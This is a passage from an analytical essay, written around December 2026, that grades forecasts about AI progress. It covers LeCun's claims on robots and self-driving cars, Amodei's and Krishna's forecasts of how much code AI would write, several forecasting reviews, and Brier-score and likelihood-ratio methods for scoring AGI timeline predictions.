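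Within those areas they drive very well. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but the gap is large. Its cars give more than half a million rides a week.

Waymo's driverless cars also make mistakes that a teenager wouldn't. On 11 November California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix. A learner who had never seen a closed freeway would probably still guess what a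 line of police cars meant. LeCun says AI lacks this kind of common sense, and its absence is what separates Waymo's cars from level five autonomy.

LeCun has sometimes made the claim too broad. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* quotes him saying that "we don't have domestic robots or self-driving cars", although Waymo already carries passengers in cars without drivers. He went on to make a narrower claim, that machines can't learn to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old can, which holds up much better. At 30 miles an hour, 20 hours of practice covers 600 miles, and Waymo's cars have driven 450,000 times as far without a driver. This comparison leaves out the roughly 100,000 waking hours the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move, but LeCun would agree, since he thinks machines need that kind of background too.

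When Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving, LeCun returned to the subject of driving. He joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence, according to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*. This is a reasonable answer to Wang, because a superintelligence should be good at nearly everything. But it doesn't address the evidence on reasoning, since many excellent mathematicians can't drive.

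### Household robots

His April 2026 description, "completely helpless", was out of date by the end of the year. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models without any special robot training on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

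Neither result is close to a 10-year-old clearing the table. A production line presents similar parts in similar places all day, while every kitchen is different. A 96% success rate would also mean frequent accidents in a home. If a robot had a 96% chance of handling each item safely, and its errors were independent, its chance of clearing 30 items without an accident would be 0.96³⁰, or about 29%. LeCun used this formula against LLMs, but it applies much better to handling dishes than to writing text, because a model can delete a bad line and try again, while a robot can't repair a plate it has broken.

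The simulated humanoid is weaker evidence still. It failed nearly two times in five, in a world where nothing really breaks.

LeCun also said in July that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" with real signals such as video and industrial sensor data. Research at his own company, AMI Labs, suggests that he was exaggerating. Three months later Quentin Garrido, a researcher there, proposed combining world models with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements and usually start from an LLM. 김 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* that Garrido presented research in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks. If the best household robot combines the two kinds of model, LeCun will have been right that LLMs needed a world model but wrong that they had nothing to contribute.

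### Verdicts

The claims that failed mostly concern work on a computer, and most of those still standing concern physical skill or lasting memory.

| LeCun's claim | Verdict in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM approach is saturating | Refuted | Progress continued, including from pretraining |
| LLMs can't really reason | Refuted | The autumn's proofs |
| LLMs certainly can't plan | Refuted for software, standing for slow and messy projects | Agents rewrote very large programs, but struggled to run a cafe |
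| LLMs lack persistent memory | Standing | Use doesn't change the model itself |
| Generative prediction only works for discrete data | Refuted as worded | Sora was already making realistic video |
| Generating pixels is doomed as a basis for action | Standing | V-JEPA's results give it some support, but "doomed" is unproven |
| AI understands the world less well than a cat | Too vague to judge | No agreed measure of understanding |
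| AI is completely helpless in the physical world | Refuted | Robots pack car parts |
| There are no level-five cars | Standing | Waymo's cars work only in certain areas and mishandled a freeway closure |
| No robot can do a 10-year-old's chores, or what a cat can do | Standing | Results so far come from factories and simulations |
| Outside mathematics and software, AI only replays human knowledge | Too vague to judge | He didn't say what would count as new |
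| Text alone can't produce human-level AI | Standing, but of little use | The leading companies don't train on text alone |

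## Who was closer on forecasts with numbers

LeCun's claims about what AI couldn't do mostly had no deadline. The skeptics made very few forecasts with both a number and a date, which are easier to score. The closest they came to a direct contest was over how much code AI would write. Amodei gave a figure and a deadline in March 2025, and Krishna, the head of IBM, answered with a much lower figure.

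### Ninety percent or thirty

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that published the transcript, that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", or between June and September 2025. He added, with less certainty, that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it.

Krishna replied at the SXSW festival in Texas that he thought "more like 20-30% of the code could get written by AI", Fortune (2025) reports. According to Slashdot's *IBM CEO Doesn't Think AI Will Replace Programmers Anytime Soon*, he reasoned that AI would handle some simple uses but that its share of many complicated ones would be "zero". Krishna gave no date, and neither man said whose code he meant.

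In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) checked the forecast about seven months after Amodei made it. He read it charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and estimated that Claude wrote around 50% of the lines that engineers merged into the company's shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%.

The share was lower across the industry. When The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* cites a survey of 1,129 senior developers by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company, that also suggests a lower share. About half of them put the AI-assisted share of their code between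 10 and 50%, with an average of 23.5%, though "AI-assisted" covers more than "AI-written".

Krishna was therefore closer when Amodei's forecast came due, even at Anthropic, where the 50% figure was 20 points above Krishna's range and 40 points below Amodei's forecast. Amodei still told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", though not uniformly. Greenblatt concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand figures, which seems fair, since Amodei had an obvious interest in being right.

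Greenblatt also estimated how badly Amodei had missed. If "three to six months" meant a median of about four and a half, Amodei was giving roughly a 65% chance that it would happen within six months and a 35% chance that it wouldn't. Greenblatt thought he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one "bit", a modest margin which means giving the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did, or over 70%.

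### About a year late

Anthropic's later figures look much better for him. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, reports that Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025 and had passed 80% by May 2026. The prospectus for the company's stock market listing later put Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 at over 90%. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the prospectus doesn't define "contribution".

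| When | What the figure covers | AI's share | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Developers across the industry | About 20–25% | Krishna |
| October 2025 | Merged lines at Anthropic | About 50% | Krishna |
| May 2026 | Merged lines at Anthropic | Over 80% | Amodei |
| September 2026 | Code contributions at Anthropic | Over 90% | Amodei |

If the last two figures measure roughly the same thing, Anthropic reached 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei made his forecast, or 8 to 12 months after the latest date he predicted. It may have reached 90% somewhat sooner. Anthropic says its 80% figure is conservative because it can't trace everything Claude wrote and because other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining code.

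Some individuals reached that point much earlier. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, Nolan (January 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. Cherny is far from a typical programmer in this respect, so his case is weak evidence about the average company.

The share of the industry's code that AI wrote in late 2026 is less certain. Anthropic points out that programmers saved about one billion sets of changes, or "commits", to the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025, and that by mid-2026 the site was on pace for about 14 billion a year. If people made as many commits by hand in 2026 as everyone made in 2025, with or without AI, automation would account for 13 of every 14 commits, or 93%. Many commits are tiny or belong to projects that nobody uses, so this doesn't show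 that AI wrote 93% of the code in working products, but it does make a share of 20 to 30% look much too low for late 2026.

Krishna never said how long his figure would hold, but his reason for it has held up poorly. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its engineers' most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is far above zero, though it may be too high because another copy of Claude judged the results.

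### How much the 90% means

Claude's share of the code can rise without people writing any less. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would be 1.6 times what the engineer merged per day in 2024. At least by this count, Claude mostly added code rather than taking over what people used to write.

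The prospectus puts output per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. A rise from 8 times to 45 times in one quarter is hard to believe, so the two figures probably count different things. That is another reason to be careful about comparing the 80% and the 90%.

Counting lines of code can also overstate the gain in useful work. METR (2026) suggests that AI might use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same job. Engineers may also be using it to write small programs they would otherwise have skipped, which METR thinks could be worth only 5 to 20% as much as ordinary code. METR notes that Anthropic's report on its Mythos model put the overall speed-up of the company's research and development "well short of" a doubling.

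Krishna's and Amodei's views on jobs were closer than their numerical forecasts. Krishna expected AI to make programmers more productive instead of replacing them. Amodei said much the same about the near term, as long as people still had to do the parts of the work AI was bad at, and later said companies might need even more engineers. Unlike Krishna, he expected AI to eventually take over those parts too.

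### Todd's review

One pair of forecasts can't show which side was generally better. Todd scored a much wider group in October 2026, looking back over 18 months. He compared AI company leaders, AI researchers, the general public, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and himself.

Nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks only by a little. He writes that someone who took what the leaders said would happen in six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

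Many of the numbers come from LEAP, a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025. LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
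| Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. He thinks one of his mistakes was to add percentage points when he should have multiplied. A score of 2% that rises by two points each period reaches 10% after four periods, but it reaches 32% if it doubles each time. A forecaster who adds points early on will quickly fall behind, although scores can't keep doubling as they near 100%.

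Even forecasters with a reputation for extreme optimism underestimated revenue. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Anthropic's prospectus shows first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, 14 times the $1.16 billion it earned in the same period a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Todd thinks his own forecast for the industry, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

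Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. This part of his review most favors the skeptics, particularly Nadella, who had said growth would come late.

### Whether the questions favored the optimists

Who was closer depends a lot on which questions were asked. Three of the five in the table measure mathematics or programming, where AI improves fastest. They aren't independent tests, because a model that gets better at one usually gets better at the others. If the panel had answered mostly questions about wages, factories and hospitals, with only a few about benchmarks, the people who expected slow change might well have been closer.

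*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers a different selection of forecasts and gives nearly the opposite impression. In it, AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it considers the eleven loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted four as missed, all because they were too optimistic, including Amodei's 90% and Musk's forecast for the end of 2025. The only hit was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. LeCun's decade and Hassabis's five to ten years are still pending.

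These results don't really conflict. The predictions that get the most attention are usually the boldest, so a list of them will contain many that were too early. A panel that asks everybody the same question also collects the cautious answers that never make the news. Todd's method is better for comparing groups, but he doesn't give company leaders' answers to the panel's questions, which this comparison needs most. His verdict on the leaders therefore seems to rest on their public remarks, which are vaguer and easier to interpret generously.

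Amodei's forecast of at most six months fits Todd's rule of thumb, but only for Anthropic's own code, where it took about 14 to 18 months to come true. Over longer periods, the rule allows for very long delays. In April 2024, Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any person in about 21 months, and three times that runs to the middle of 2029. Amodei's January 2025 forecast, that powerful AI would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, would stretch to about the end of 2033. That overlaps with the range of 2030 to 2035 that Hassabis gave the same year. Todd doesn't claim that the rule works for forecasts of several years, but if it did, the leaders could be only "a little" too optimistic and Hassabis's original dates could still be right.

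Todd also has a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, which some readers dismissed as believing company hype, and he now writes a newsletter about AGI. A finding that nearly everyone was too slow supports his argument against those readers and helps his newsletter. He deserves credit for publishing his own misses with numbers, but they are convenient for him because they suggest that his article was too cautious. The scores don't depend on his opinion, so his bias is more likely to affect which questions he emphasizes.

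### Researchers on mathematics

The largest forecasting error in Todd's review came from AI researchers. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an important open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium problems. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

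If researchers believed the chance was the same every year, their median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd did little better, with 7% by December 2027. These are bad forecasts, but 4% events sometimes happen, and a single question can't show that a whole profession is poor at forecasting.

LeCun said in March 2024 that LLMs couldn't really reason. His view was blunter than that of most researchers but not eccentric, since the typical published researcher in the survey, nine months later, thought this kind of mathematics was about three decades away. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who forecast it correctly, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

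### Enthusiasts who were right about 2025

Not everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most respondents had found the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it. The group was unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

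| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
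| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were very close on two of the benchmarks, too low on two and somewhat too high on one. Their median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than the 32% that Todd, who was more bullish than most of his panel, predicted for the end of 2026. So the people who did best already believed in very fast progress. But they missed badly on revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry.

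They were also overconfident about revenue. Some of them gave ranges that were each supposed to have an 80% chance of containing the answer, but Epoch AI found that only 58% of the revenue ranges did.

Participants who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, though the difference was small enough to be chance. A long AGI timeline evidently didn't make people worse at predicting next year's scores. Epoch AI explains that two people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. It gives the example of Erdil, who has a long timeline and doubts that benchmarks show how close AGI is.

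Benchmark forecasts are weak evidence for settling the argument over AGI. If Ng had forecast a FrontierMath score of 20% in 2025, he would have been far off, but that wouldn't have shown that AGI was closer than he thought. Nearly everyone underestimated revenue, which is somewhat better evidence because customers presumably pay for AI that helps them.

Any forecaster ought to beat a simple formula that continues the current trend. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews a 2022 contest in which superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. Individually, neither group's forecasters beat that formula or one that assumed no change. Many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely disasters, which helped the formulas. In AI the trend has been steep, so continuing it produces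 bold forecasts, which is roughly how Amodei arrives at his. A forecaster who expects the trend to slow needs a good reason and should say when it will happen.

### A skeptic with many dated claims

Ed Zitron, a technology commentator, has made many predictions. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of them, without requesting good or bad ones, and then read the posts it linked to. Luu dropped claims that couldn't be disproved and claims that were bound to come true, such as a prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, since any company losing money has to do one or the other. He scored only predictions that had already come due.

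Luu found that Zitron was wrong on nearly all of these forecasts and that his reasoning was usually wrong too. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% in 2025. He also thought Google's target of 500 million Gemini app users was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired for it, but the app reached 750 million.

Overconfidence made Zitron's record worse. Luu reads some of his statements as claims of at least 99.9999% certainty, and someone that sure should be wrong at most about once in a million predictions.

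Luu did all the scoring himself, plainly finds Zitron exasperating, and expects that his article contains errors. But he doesn't seem to favor optimists. His earlier review of famous futurists found them generally wrong too, including Ray Kurzweil, who is known for predicting extremely fast progress. Luu puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% on a set of predictions for which Kurzweil's supporters claim 86%.

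LeCun and Hassabis might have done better than Zitron if they had made as many predictions. Zitron argued that AI had stopped improving and that the companies behind it were failing, and neither of them went that far. They also know far more about the technology. Still, his record shows that skeptics of AI companies can be badly wrong too when they put dates on their predictions.

Under Luu's rules, only two of the skeptics' statements could be scored. LeCun correctly said that human-level AI wouldn't come in 2025, and Mensch's forecast about retraining was partly right. Two results are far too few to separate skill from luck. The other statements can't be scored because Mensch's rejection of AGI and Nadella's growth benchmark aren't predictions, Krishna's 20 to 30% has no date, and Hassabis's and Ng's dates haven't arrived.

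Amodei's miss is visible largely because he gave a number and a deadline. Greenblatt worried that criticizing him for the miss would discourage executives from making specific predictions, and he offered to praise those who kept making them. Zitron had already written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found that he made fewer dated predictions afterwards.

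## How to score a forecast that has not come due

Musk's deadline has passed, and nearly all the others are still ahead. The table lists the main forecasts roughly by due date, with what could settle each one sooner.

| Forecast | Falls due | What could settle it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Already missed |
| Altman: an internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Altman announcing one |
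| Huang: a normal person's scores on tests | November 2028 | Success, which has arguably come |
| LeCun: no human-level AI within five years | December 2028 | Human-level AI, which would prove him wrong |
| LeCun: a new AI paradigm | January 2028 to January 2030 | A new design taking over early |
| LeCun: LLMs no longer the central component | January 2030 | A new design displacing them |
| Hassabis: AGI in 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | AGI before 2029, which would prove him wrong |
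| Ng: AGI decades away | 2040s or later | AGI, which would prove him wrong |

The Hassabis row uses his forecast from May and June 2026. In October he changed it to a range that ends in October 2029, so AGI in 2030 would make his older forecast right and his newer one wrong.

A forecast that something will happen by a certain date can come true at any time before then, but it can fail only when the date passes. The reverse is true of a floor forecast, which says that something will not happen before a certain date. LeCun's five-year floor could fail tomorrow, but nobody can call it correct before December 2028. He shouldn't get three fifths of the credit just because three of the five years have passed. If AI keeps improving, his forecast is most likely to fail in the last two years.

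### Why the optimists lose first

Until AGI arrives, any list that counts only settled AGI forecasts will favor the skeptics. Suppose five people name 2025, 2027, 2030, 2040 and 2060 as the year AGI will arrive, and it hasn't arrived by the start of 2029. The first two are wrong and the other three haven't been proven wrong, whether AGI is one year away or sixty.

AI Forecast Ledger leaves forecasts out of its totals until they settle, which is sensible but favors cautious forecasters. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an anonymous tracker, favors them even more, because its rules make it hard for them to be marked wrong. It marks "AGI by 2025" as wrong, but it doesn't penalize people who said something wouldn't happen and then saw it happen, unless they were clearly wrong about the direction.

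Critics also sometimes announce a result early. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* treated one scenario author's later date as the final result. In November 2026, the group behind the scenario went back to expecting an explosion in AI research in 2027. Marcus may still turn out to be right, but he was reporting a change of opinion, which can't settle a forecast.

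Someone who gives a median date thinks the event is as likely to come after it as before, so the date can pass without the forecast being a bad one. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a set of dates to which AI experts had attached 50% confidence, and found that the experts had placed six milestones too early and six too late. Good median dates should split about evenly like this. If all twelve had been too early, that would have shown a bias, but a single miss would have shown very little.

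Ord makes a related complaint in Forethought, using the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. When Ord was writing, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work. But he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then, his median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. A critic who dismissed his forecast at the end of 2028 because such AI had not arrived would be faulting him for an outcome he had thought more likely than not.

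### What the Brier score separates

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

| Chance given to AGI by the end of 2026 | Score if it hasn't arrived | Score if it has |
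|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

If the year ends without AGI, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance beats one who gave it 50% by 0.24 on the Brier score. A forecaster who gave it 1% beats the one who gave it 10% by only 0.0099, about a twenty-fourth as much. The score therefore separates optimists from doubters well enough, but someone who thought AGI was quite possible, though unlikely so soon, does almost as well as someone who thought the whole idea was silly.

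The forecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk did give probabilities. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, the superforecasters put the chance of AGI at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI experts said 9%, 46% and 87%, though there were only five of them. Both groups were forecasting when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, which is an odd but clear test.

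If Bostrom hasn't done so by 2030, the superforecasters will score 0.0001 and the experts 0.0081, a difference too small to matter. If he has, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83. That gap is also modest, even though the experts would have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, because the Brier score adds little penalty for having called an event nearly impossible rather than merely unlikely.

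This does not make 1% a bad forecast. If the true chance is 1%, the superforecasters will score slightly better 99 times in 100. But if the event has not happened by 2030, they will have gained only that small advantage, which would not prove that they understood AI better.

### Three and a half years without AGI

A likelihood ratio shows more directly how much the evidence favors one forecast over another. It is the probability one forecast gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave it. A ratio of 1 means the outcome favors neither forecast.

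To use it here, the executives' loose remarks have to become probabilities. The simplest assumption is that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year in which it hasn't arrived yet. If the median is *m* years, the probability of no AGI after *t* years is

P(no AGI) = 2^(−*t*/*m*)

The probability is a half after *m* years, a quarter after 2*m* years, and so on. Medians of 2, 10 and 30 years roughly represent the forecasts of the boldest executives, people who said about a decade, and Ng, respectively. The count starts in June 2023, near the beginning of the dispute, and reaches 3.5 years by December 2026.

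| Median | Chance of AGI in each year | Probability of no AGI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 0.30 |
| 10 years | 7% | 0.78 |
| 30 years | 2% | 0.92 |

If AGI hasn't arrived, that favors the ten-year view over the two-year view by 2.6 to 1 (0.78 divided by 0.30), but it favors the thirty-year view over the ten-year view by only 1.2 to 1. Someone who thought all three equally likely in June 2023 should now give the two-year view about 15%, down from a third, the ten-year view 39% and the thirty-year view 46%.

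If AGI still hasn't come by autumn 2031, the ten-year view will lead the two-year view by 10 to 1. Even if AGI still doesn't come, the thirty-year view won't lead the ten-year view by 2 to 1 until June 2038, or by 10 to 1 until about 2073. A few more years without AGI would therefore be little reason to rate Ng's forecast above LeCun's or Hassabis's 2025 forecast.

### If AGI arrived in September

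The result changes if Huang and Brockman were right that AGI arrived in September 2026, which is 3.25 years after the clock starts. The comparison then needs the probability density at that moment, meaning the chance per year that each view gave to an arrival just then:

*f*(*t*) = (ln 2 / *m*) · 2^(−*t*/*m*)

where ln 2 is about 0.69.

| Median | Density in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.112 |
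| 10 years | 0.055 |
| 30 years | 0.021 |

On this reading, the two-year view beats the ten-year view by 2.0 to 1, even though it expected AGI more than a year too early. The thirty-year view loses to the ten-year view by 2.6 to 1 and to the two-year view by more than 5 to 1.

How strictly someone defines AGI therefore matters more than all the evidence from the time elapsed so far. Accepting the September claims turns a 2.6 to 1 lead for the ten-year view into a 2 to 1 lead for the two-year view, a more than fivefold swing. Ng would object that no system has met his stricter definition, but if he is scored by that definition, his results can't go in the same column as Huang's.

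Under the same formula, a two-year median scores better than a ten-year one if AGI arrives before about spring 2029, and worse if it arrives later. A ten-year median scores better than a thirty-year one if AGI arrives before about 2047. Hassabis's October range includes spring 2029, so if that range is right, the bold and cautious forecasts of 2023 could score nearly the same.

### What the calculation leaves out

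The constant yearly chance is an assumption, but it closely matches the combined forecast from a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. That forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A constant yearly chance with a median of 24 years gives 11% by 2027.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance of AGI fits individual executives much less well. In January 2026, Hassabis stood by even odds of AGI by the end of 2030. With a constant chance, that implies a 13% chance of AGI arriving during 2026, and he would probably have given a much lower figure.

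LeCun's "clearly not in the next 5 years" fits worst. Taken literally, it gives AGI no chance of arriving before December 2028. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he gains at most 1.14 to 1 over someone with a thirty-year median, who already gave that outcome about 88%. If it arrives sooner, he loses by an infinite amount. He surely didn't mean zero, but 1% and 5% would produce very different scores, and he never said which was closer.

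*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the same difficulty with surveys, even though respondents supply numbers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst has to fit a full curve through those three points and then combine everyone's curves, and both steps involve judgment. The executives usually give one point or none. FutureSearch, which tracks forecasters' AGI dates, says that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions and that those who do rarely update them. Hassabis is an exception because he has made specific predictions and updated them.

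The calculation counts 2023 to 2026 only as three and a half years without AGI. Its biggest omission is the progress AI made in that time, from failing at long multiplication to solving famous open problems. That progress is also evidence about when AGI will arrive, and it could easily outweigh the evidence from the years that passed without it.

The surveyed researchers' median of 2054 for a major unsolved mathematics problem implied about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. If, purely for illustration, someone with a thirty-year AGI median had said 4% and someone with a ten-year median 12%, the solution would favor the ten-year view by 3 to 1. The absence of AGI over the whole period slightly favors the thirty-year view, but it would be outweighed by the solution, leaving the ten-year view ahead by more than 2.5 to 1.

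Such results should count for more if people with different AGI dates expected different progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later. But Ng distrusts benchmarks, so a high score should change his view less than it would change the view of someone who had predicted a low one.

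Researchers' earlier forecasts suggest that they underestimated the pace of AI progress in this period. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. Over the same year, their median forecast for human-level machines moved 13 years closer. These errors mostly run in one direction, unlike the dozen in Asterisk's list, which are balanced. They are a better reason to doubt long timelines than anything Huang has announced.

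### Scoring a forecast by its path

Forecasters can make a long-range forecast easier to score early by saying what should happen along the way. *AI 2027* did so in detail, and two of its authors have already graded its predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the measured progress on each quantitative prediction with the progress in the scenario. A result of 1 would have meant that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 that it was half as fast.

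They put the overall pace at about 65%, then revised it to around 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the scenario's move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The 65% figure came from averaging the categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75% from the start, with a median of 84%. Todd, citing the group's later work, puts the pace at 70 to 90%.

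So a forecast that many people expect to fail at the end of 2027 was running late, but not absurdly late. The forecasters graded themselves, which calls for some caution, but they published their predictions in advance and anyone can repeat the grading. Nobody can grade Ng this way because he named no milestones.

### Where forecasters stood in late 2026

Professional forecasters can't settle whether the executives' dates are right, but their revisions give some idea of how those dates may turn out. According to FutureSearch, the *AI 2027* group's medians gradually moved later during 2025, then two members moved theirs much earlier in early 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers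 than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported a slight change in August.

November's change was much bigger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. They mean AI so good at research that a company would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given even odds that such an AI would arrive before 2029.

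Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

When a model gives a 4% chance to something that then seems to happen, either the model or the measurement is wrong. The group concluded that its model was wrong but could not establish why. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, the low end would mean a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2 times, which would justify a much smaller update.

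The group tried several other methods, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence because many of the methods use figures about the same company, and some use its employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. The group said it had published quickly and might have made errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

Other forecasters moved the same way. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report, whose last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, and he scored the previous ten as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. But as Lee objects, Benaich hasn't defined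 AGI, so he will be able to choose a definition when he grades this prediction in a year's time.

The largest disagreement is with LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI had to be on sale, beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as that professional.

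| Forecaster | When | What they forecast | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
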